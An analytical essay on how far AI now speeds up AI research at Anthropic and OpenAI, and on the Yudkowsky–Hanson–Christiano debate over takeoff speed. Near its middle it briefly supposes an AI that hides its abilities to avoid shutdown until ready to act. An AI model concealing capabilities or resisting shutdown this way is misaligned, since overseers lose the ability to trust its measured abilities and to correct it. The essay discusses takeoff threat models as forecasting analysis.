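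Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A grader that was always too generous would inflate both the February and August figures, so the rise is more reliable than the level. But because the index has a threshold, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work to AL4 by August if many tasks were just below it in February.

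The test of research judgement needs even more careful interpretation. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, a score of 50% doesn't mean Claude's judgement is equal to a researcher's. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. With so few cases, each score is also uncertain by about 8 points either way. The rise from 51% to 64% in how often Claude's choice was rated better is encouraging evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher.

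Claude is much stronger when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 made it 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was. This may be why the best models gained so little in METR's expenditure test. The two tests used different models and programs, but a laboratory's own training code is probably more like the program in METR's test, which experts had already improved.

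Anthropic has also had agents run a research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Claude's agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours of combined working time, about ten times the researchers' hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. But the agents designed all the experiments themselves, which is a much larger part of research than writing code.

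OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set this standard and judged the result itself. Its figure of 3.1 agent-days measures how much its staff use agents, not what the agents achieve. High-level planning is still a tiny share of what they write, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent activity.

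### Why 80% of the code isn't 80% of the research

A hypothetical research project takes 100 days: 30 to write code, 10 to review it, 10 to choose and interpret experiments, and 50 to run them. If AI writes 80% of the code instantly and people write the rest at their usual speed, coding takes 6 days instead of 30. The project then takes 76 days, so research is only about 1.3 times as fast.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

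speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k),

where p is the share of the time that AI affects and k is how many times faster it makes that part. Even if k is infinite, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Change | Days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 80% of the code instantly | 76 | 1.3 |
| AI writes all the code instantly | 70 | 1.4 |
| The same, but people have twice as much code to review | 80 | 1.25 |
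| AI writes and reviews all the code instantly | 60 | 1.7 |
| The same, and experiments take half as long | 35 | 2.9 |

Anthropic has run into the problem in the third row. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and the company now also has an automated reviewer check every change.

The example understates the gain if researchers do other work while their experiments run. The project takes 50 days of a researcher's own time, or 20 if AI writes all the code. Each researcher could then run two and a half times as many projects, but would need two and a half times as many chips. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though the company's supply of chips had also grown.

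Counting code has another weakness, because AI makes it easy to do work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But no one would have spent four years on it, so the fixes made Anthropic's system more reliable without saving four years of research.

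### How much faster research has become

The employees' estimate of a fourfold gain covers more than code, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic also expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. Technical workers in a broader METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold.

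The best outside evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR concluded overall in November 2026 that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused at least half of the extra progress, it made research at least 1.5 times as fast. The same calculation gives at least 1.15 times at the low end of METR's range and at least 2 times at the high end.

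This estimate agrees with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which about six weeks earlier had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Neither estimate establishes that AI alone has doubled the pace. Both are also compatible with the employees' answers, because by Amdahl's law, speeding up 44% of the work fourfold makes the whole 1.5 times as fast.

METR's result surprised some well-informed people, including its own team. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal of evidence from METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the exact size of the effect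 is hard to determine.

Thezvi emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation has little support, because a single change of pace could be either the start of a runaway process or the result of a permanent 1.5-fold boost, which would produce one faster period and no further acceleration. The analysis of bottlenecks might help to distinguish the two, but it is among the parts Anthropic removed.

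### Whether the feedback could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to put numbers into their condition before METR finished its investigation. They rewrote it as

(growth of efficiency / growth of research effort) × x × 6.5 > 1.

Here x is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model gains 6.5 points when its effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first term is 1 and x has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

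They then estimated the actual value. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, research effort rose by

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 9%

per point, well below 15%. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers about 12 times as productive.

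However, the answer is quite sensitive to the first term. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains run far above threefold (see the section on computing power). Only that figure changes in the next table.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold per index point | Compared with the estimate of 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | well above it |
| 6-fold | 9% | about equal |
| 10-fold | 7% | below it |

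Cunningham and colleagues also list a 10-fold estimate that covers all stages of training. With that figure, the calculation would imply that the feedback is already strong enough. Correcting other errors would have the opposite effect. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it applies to people's tasks, which are only part of research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the feedback falls short, but it shows which quantities laboratories would need to measure.

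The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If researchers' productivity doubled over the last four of the 16 points, the recent rate would be ln 2 / 4, or 17% per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the rate has been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Even then, the acceleration might be narrow. AI that is good at tuning algorithms could quickly get better at that without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, and expect it mainly in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. The acceleration could still spread to other work if, for example, AI discovered a way for models to learn new skills from much less data.

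### What experts expect

In a METR survey published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance. Fifteen months later, METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a doubling of the pace of progress, with a tripling at the top of its range. Those forecasts now look too low, though the estimate covers only one company.

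Predictions of full automation are bolder. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies would benefit if investors believed such forecasts, but they also warn about the dangers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

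Automation and acceleration are separate predictions. AIs could build their successors without human help, with each generation taking longer than the last, as in the right-hand column of the first table. Acceleration can also come before full automation. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR said the report missed this possibility. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But METR's investigators concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

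*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. The public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that would help, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as many chips, or both.

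## What a surprising milestone says about takeoff speed

By the time AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing about takeoff for nine years. They had debated it on Overcoming Bias in 2008 and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expected what he called "FOOM", in which one AI improves itself within weeks or even hours until it is far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but he thought many AIs and companies would improve together by trading and building on each other's work.

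The disagreement affects what safety research can achieve. If one system pulls far ahead, its designers might protect the world by making sure its values don't change. Hanson argued that with many similarly capable AIs, protecting the world would also take strong global governance, which he thought unlikely any time soon.

### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Each of his three premises disputed a view he attributed to Hanson.

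His first premise was that a simple design had beaten accumulated human knowledge. Hanson thought that AIs would need a lot of knowledge about each subject and that their basic design, or architecture, mattered less. People had developed Go openings and tactics over centuries, but AlphaGo Zero used none of them and played better than the AlphaGo versions that did.

AlphaGo Zero could learn Go in days because a computer can play the game as fast as its chips allow. Its three days of training contained 4.9 million games, which would take one person about 560 years at an hour per game. Faster chips wouldn't speed up learning in the same way if each attempt required waiting for a crop to grow or a patient to recover.

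Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn from itself. But people still needed centuries to learn it. He said Hanson's position now required the rest of the world to contain vital facts that even a very fast AI couldn't learn quickly. Yudkowsky wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. Slow progress in driving and housework gives that assumption some support, at least for physical tasks.

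The second premise was that one laboratory had pulled far ahead. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, this shouldn't happen, because an AI for any subject would need parts from many companies, and rivals could buy the same parts. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that, and that if others couldn't copy it, it was because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's skill at using published ideas, or both.

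DeepMind's lead in Go was temporary. By 2022 anyone could download KataGo, which was also superhuman. But this doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because although a few years' lead in a board game harmed no one, the same lead in general intelligence might be decisive.

The third premise was that the gain had been very fast without any self-improvement. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky had mostly based his case for FOOM on AI that redesigns itself. Now, he said, Go programs had gone from being too weak to threaten professionals to being far stronger than them in two years, just because people had improved and simplified the design. He concluded that self-improvement wasn't necessary for something that looks like FOOM.

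Two years is still far longer than the weeks or hours he described in the debate. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to surpass the version that beat Lee Sedol, which is closer to his timescale, but that figure leaves out the years DeepMind's researchers spent on the method.

He accepted that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI. But he argued that if even general AI had to develop slowly, one subject at a time, with help from a large market, progress in narrow AI shouldn't look like this. He also admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against such rapid progress. AlphaGo Zero can still favour his view over Hanson's, but only because it was even less likely under Hanson's.

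### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied that he had always accepted that AI could speed up economic growth, but doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world combined across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was an impressive new tool, but he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or even close to it.

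He also argued that most software solves problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and that the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He admitted that, with enough good tools, a few obvious combinations might do almost every job, and the team that found the last tool might then leap ahead of everyone. He thought this unlikely, but he didn't think anyone could easily prove either view wrong. The best evidence would be how complicated the strongest *broad* systems turned out to be, and in 2017 the only real example was the human brain.

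Hanson was right that we can learn little about this from success at one narrow task, but he gave too little weight to how DeepMind had improved the program. The AlphaGo that beat Lee was a combination of the kind he described, and DeepMind made it stronger by removing many of its parts. That is at least slight evidence that complexity is sometimes a temporary substitute for a better design.

Hanson later argued that one large advance in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often advances of each size occur, just as one very large earthquake shouldn't much change such estimates for earthquakes. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

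His argument depends on how much relevant history there is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 past advances were big jumps. One more big jump raises the share from 5% to 5.1%. If there were only ten past advances and one was a big jump, one more raises the share from 10% to 18%. Hanson wanted to use the whole history of innovation, and he saw big jumps as exceptions in it, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. Yudkowsky thought AI differed from most technologies, which would leave a much shorter history to learn from.

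In a podcast that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. Hanson named two jumps in a row and his test of whether citations in machine learning are unusually concentrated in a few papers.

### Industry or innovation

By 2021 Christiano had become the best-known defender of gradual progress, though Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. That September, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) held a long online discussion to find the source of their disagreement.

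Christiano thought that important technologies grow like industries. A new invention usually works badly at first. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly, but planes had to become much better before they mattered to most people, and by then many companies were improving them. When many people are looking for improvements, they find the easy ones early, and no single improvement is very large.

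Christiano therefore expected big jumps mainly where few people had worked. He saw AlphaGo as the result of a field passing from individual programmers to a large laboratory. A company can easily spend a hundred times as much as anyone has before on a problem that has attracted only $1 million, but not on one where others already spend $1 trillion, because that would take most of the world's annual output. He expected spending on AI to reach trillions of dollars before AI became powerful enough to take over its own development.

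Yudkowsky answered that well-funded fields can still neglect important approaches. The world spent heavily on transport while the Wright brothers worked on their plane, and on weapons before anyone built a nuclear one, but very little of the money went to the approach that worked. He thought investors might similarly spend a trillion dollars on the whole field of AI, yet one company might put $1 billion into the crucial method before anyone else had put in $100 million. Christiano's picture requires investors to recognise the right method early, and Yudkowsky didn't think real investors were good enough to do that.

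A week later, in a further discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano made his estimate of AlphaGo's lead over the trend and called nuclear weapons the outer limit of what he found plausible. The Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars. The country that ran it accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, which he didn't think was a coincidence. But by his own estimate the project was only a couple of per cent of all munitions spending, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of a small project at the edge of a huge field.

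How much a jump surprises people therefore depends partly on how they define the field. In 1940, many groups were working on military technology, but few were working on nuclear weapons. Applying Christiano's rule to AI requires knowing whether the decisive system will come from methods that are already widely funded.

### Thresholds and the length of a takeoff

Yudkowsky also argued that gradual technical progress can cross a threshold beyond which the results change completely. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999, the reaction dies out, and if they produce 1,001, it grows. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would become about 45 in the first case and about 22 billion in the second.

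Astral Codex Ten objects that AI research has no equivalent of neutrons dying out. An AI that makes one improvement keeps it, so even a slow AI's improvements eventually add up, and the important question is how long that takes. Christiano also imagined measuring how long each AI would need to reach superintelligence without human help, and guessed that this time would halve every year.

The next table shows what his guess implies if this year's system would need eight years.

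| System built in year | Years it needs | Year in which it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |

The systems from years 2 and 3 finish first, so the takeoff lasts one or two years. A system that could do the same work in two hours would come 13 years after the one that needs two years, long after the takeoff had ended.

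The starting figure hardly affects this result. If the time needed halves every h years, the system that finishes first needs about

h / ln 2 = 1.44 × h

years. With h = 1, that is a little under a year and a half. With a halving time of one month, it would be about six weeks.

Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore disagreed mainly about how fast this time will fall once an AI can improve itself at all. As Cotra put it, Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to something quite short, while Christiano expected it to start long and shrink steadily. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement. AlphaGo Zero is not direct evidence on this question, because it never worked on its own design.

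### Smooth inside the laboratory, sudden outside

OpenAI had released Codex, a model that writes computer programs, the month before the discussion. To Yudkowsky, a highly capable program had appeared suddenly. Christiano expected Codex to become more useful smoothly, with the size of each public step depending on when a company chose to release something. Both descriptions can be true, because Yudkowsky was comparing Codex with earlier products, while Christiano was thinking of the models behind it, which improved steadily as they grew.

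Delaying publication can make steady progress look like a large jump. Suppose hobbyists hold the public record in some task at 100 points and raise it by 5 points a year. A laboratory starts work in secret at 60 points and gains a steady 30 points a year. It catches up after 1.6 years, and if it publishes then, outsiders see no jump. If it waits until the end of the second year, it has 120 points to the hobbyists' 110, which puts it 2 years ahead of the public trend. It is 7 years ahead by the end of the third year and 12 by the end of the fourth.

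The laboratory's progress is the same in every case, and only the publication date changes. Christiano acknowledged that a newcomer improving faster could cause a jump this way, but he bet that newcomers would usually publish while still close to the old record. Companies that sell AI have a good reason to publish early, since they earn nothing from an unreleased model, but laboratories that worry about misuse or helping competitors have reasons to wait.

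A takeoff could therefore be slow for the people who build the AI and fast for everyone else. The engineers could test weaker versions and learn from their failures, while governments would have little time to react. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff uses world economic output, so it would not show any of the warning the engineers had if the company kept its models to itself.

Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect that outsiders would get little warning. Laws and habits delay new products, so he could imagine a company with the technology for a true self-driving car reaching superintelligence years before regulators approved the car. A slightly weaker, earlier AI might also go unnoticed, because it wasn't the result that persuaded the company's board to spend $100 million on a larger version. And an AI trying to avoid being shut down might hide its abilities until it was ready to act,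 which would make even the laboratory's own graphs misleading.

### Choosing the analogies

Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". Christiano compared AI with things that developed slowly: the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, computers and ships. Yudkowsky replied with things that developed fast: nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. There are so many possible comparisons that either side can find some to support its view.

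Each also accused the other of doing this. Yudkowsky said that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries with smooth graphs. He suggested that even nuclear weapons would look ordinary if one plotted destruction against everything the industry had spent. Christiano replied that he and others had looked at every example they could find, and he asked for more cases like nuclear weapons. The AI Impacts study partly supports both men, since it found several very large jumps, but they accounted for a small part of progress.

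The two men disagreed most over human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky took this to show that a modest change in a mind can bring many new abilities at once. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for technology or science, so easy improvements in those skills could go unused for a long time. AI companies, he argued, do try to make their products useful and would adopt such improvements as soon as they found them.

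Christiano's answer is good, though it works better for abilities that companies know how to measure and sell. It also shows that analogies are more useful when they explain why a case should resemble AI. Unlike a bare list of fast or slow inventions, the claim that jumps happen where few people have worked is one that researchers could check against technologies neither man had picked.

### How much one jump should change a forecast

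When Christiano and colleagues returned to AlphaGo Zero during the discussion, he asked what it was evidence for, and over what alternative. An example with invented numbers gives one possible answer. On view A, 20% of AI projects produce a big jump, while on view B only 5% do. Someone who starts out thinking the two views are equally likely then hears about a jump.

By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by

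(probability of the evidence on view A) / (probability of the evidence on view B).

If the person picked one project at random and it turned out to be a jump, this ratio is 20/5 = 4, so even odds become 4 to 1, or 80% for view A.

But people talk about AlphaGo because it was surprising, and they would be talking about another project if that one had jumped instead. Suppose there were 20 independent projects and any big jump would have made the news. The person then learns only that at least one project jumped. The chance of that is 99% (1 − 0.8²⁰) on view A and 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) on view B. The ratio is only 1.54, so the probability of view A rises to 61%.

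| What the person learns | Probability on view A | Probability on view B | New probability of view A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen project jumped | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| At least one of 20 jumped | 99% | 64% | 61% |
| At least two of 20 jumped | 93% | 26% | 78% |
| Exactly one of 20 jumped | 6% | 38% | 13% |

With 100 projects instead of 20, at least one jump would be almost certain on either view, so hearing about one would hardly help you choose between them. The evidence gets weaker as the number of projects that could have made the news grows.

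In the last row, the evidence counts against the view that jumps are common, even though it includes the same jump. We should expect about four jumps among 20 projects on view A and about one on view B. If someone has checked all 20 and found only AlphaGo, the 19 ordinary projects outweigh it. A list of famous breakthroughs can't show this, because it leaves out the projects that made ordinary progress.

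Hanson's remark about two jumps in a row also fits. Two jumps among 20 projects raise the probability of view A to 78%, and if two randomly chosen projects both jumped, it would rise to 94%. But the jumps have to be independent. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero came from the same team and used much the same methods, so they don't count as two. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the first AlphaGo had shocked him more than Zero, which already had a precedent. AlphaFold 2 is a better candidate for a second case because it addressed a different problem, but it came from the same company.

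The example also assumes that people can recognise a big jump. Suppose they mistake an ordinary advance for a big jump 10% of the time. A randomly chosen project would then look like a big jump 28% of the time on view A and 14.5% on view B, and the probability of view A would rise to 66% instead of 80%. This is a serious concern for AlphaGo because its lead over the trend could have been anything from a few years to more than a decade.

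Finally, someone can believe that jumps are common in AI projects and still doubt that takeoff will be fast. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 40% chance if view A is right and a 20% chance if view B is right. If the two views are equally likely, the overall chance is 30%. Raising the probability of view A to 61% raises the overall chance only to 32%, and even the random sample would raise it only to 36%. Different numbers would give different results, but getting from a milestone in one game to a conclusion about takeoff takes several uncertain steps, and each one weakens the evidence.

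### What language models have done to each side's premises

Hanson had said that the best evidence would come from broad systems, and language models are the first artificial systems that are broad. The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written after the release of GPT-4, scores the predictions in the original 700-page debate. It concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, but the result varies by topic.

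Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on simplicity. GPT-3 is mostly one large transformer, while Hanson had expected broad ability to require a much more complicated system. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in facts about the world by hand, and language models took nothing from it. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued AI would be. The essay's author searched the debate for a clear forecast of this kind and couldn't find one, so Yudkowsky deserves less credit than if he had made one.

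On human knowledge, language models favour Hanson. They learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, and companies work hard on choosing it. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credited 18 people with work on data, more than it credited with work on the architecture. AlphaStar had also needed human games to reach its level. (The essay says the same of OpenAI's Dota 2 program, but that one learned from self-play.)

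Yudkowsky's premise has become a little more plausible since then, because language models now also learn from practice in mathematics and programming, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. But they do this only after training on a large part of what people have written. The knowledge Hanson thought essential did matter, although nobody had to enter it by hand.

Yudkowsky's clearest miss was on computing power. In 2008 he guessed that a well-designed program could roughly match human intelligence on an ordinary desktop computer of that year, or perhaps even one from 1996. Such a design may exist, but nobody has found it, and progress since then has relied on vast amounts of computing power. That reliance makes a sudden takeoff by one small group less likely, because large numbers of chips are expensive and hard to hide.

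The premise that one laboratory can pull far ahead is also weaker now. Nearly all AI projects have adopted the transformer, and a better way to train it can help with text, speech and images alike. Yudkowsky had expected projects to be so different that an improvement to one would seldom help another. The leading companies have stayed fairly close to one another, at least in the models they release. Sharing what a model has learned is harder, and as several readers of the essay pointed out, companies still train most new models from scratch.

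One of those readers thought it too early to judge most of the predictions, but gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on general architectures and short timelines, and Hanson a clear advantage on computing power and massive investment. That division seems fair, and it means that language models don't simply fall somewhere between the two men's positions. They combine a simple design with a need for huge resources and most of the world's writing, which fits neither original position very well.

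People also disagree about whether GPT-3 was a jump. In comments that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well models predict text. The writer Gwern replied that trends continue only when somebody finds a new method to replace one that has run out, as happened in Go. He added that nobody could predict from the measure which abilities a model with a given score would have.

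Christiano accepted that such measures can be uninformative, and offered to forecast income, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky preferred. His forecasts from 2021 have had mixed results. He expected income from Codex to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Even from $10 million in 2022, doubling annually would have reached only about $80 million in 2025, and coding assistants earned far more. He also expected competition to erode the chipmaker Nvidia's large profit on each chip, but Nvidia became one of the most valuable companies in the world. That counts somewhat against his view, because one company kept a large lead in a field where others had strong reasons to catch up.

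Christiano's broader prediction has done better. He expected useful but flawed AI to attract rapidly growing investment long before anything like superintelligence, and it has. Yudkowsky had said that the most extreme version of this, with trillions of dollars going into AI, was close to forbidden by his model. But Yudkowsky made few forecasts that could fail. The olympiad bet, which he won against Christiano, was a rare exception. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap in two, so neither outcome would give his view much support.

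Yudkowsky always considered self-improvement the most important part of his case, and neither AlphaGo Zero nor GPT-3 tested it. The speed-up of research inside AI laboratories is the first direct evidence about self-improvement, but it is too recent to settle the matter.
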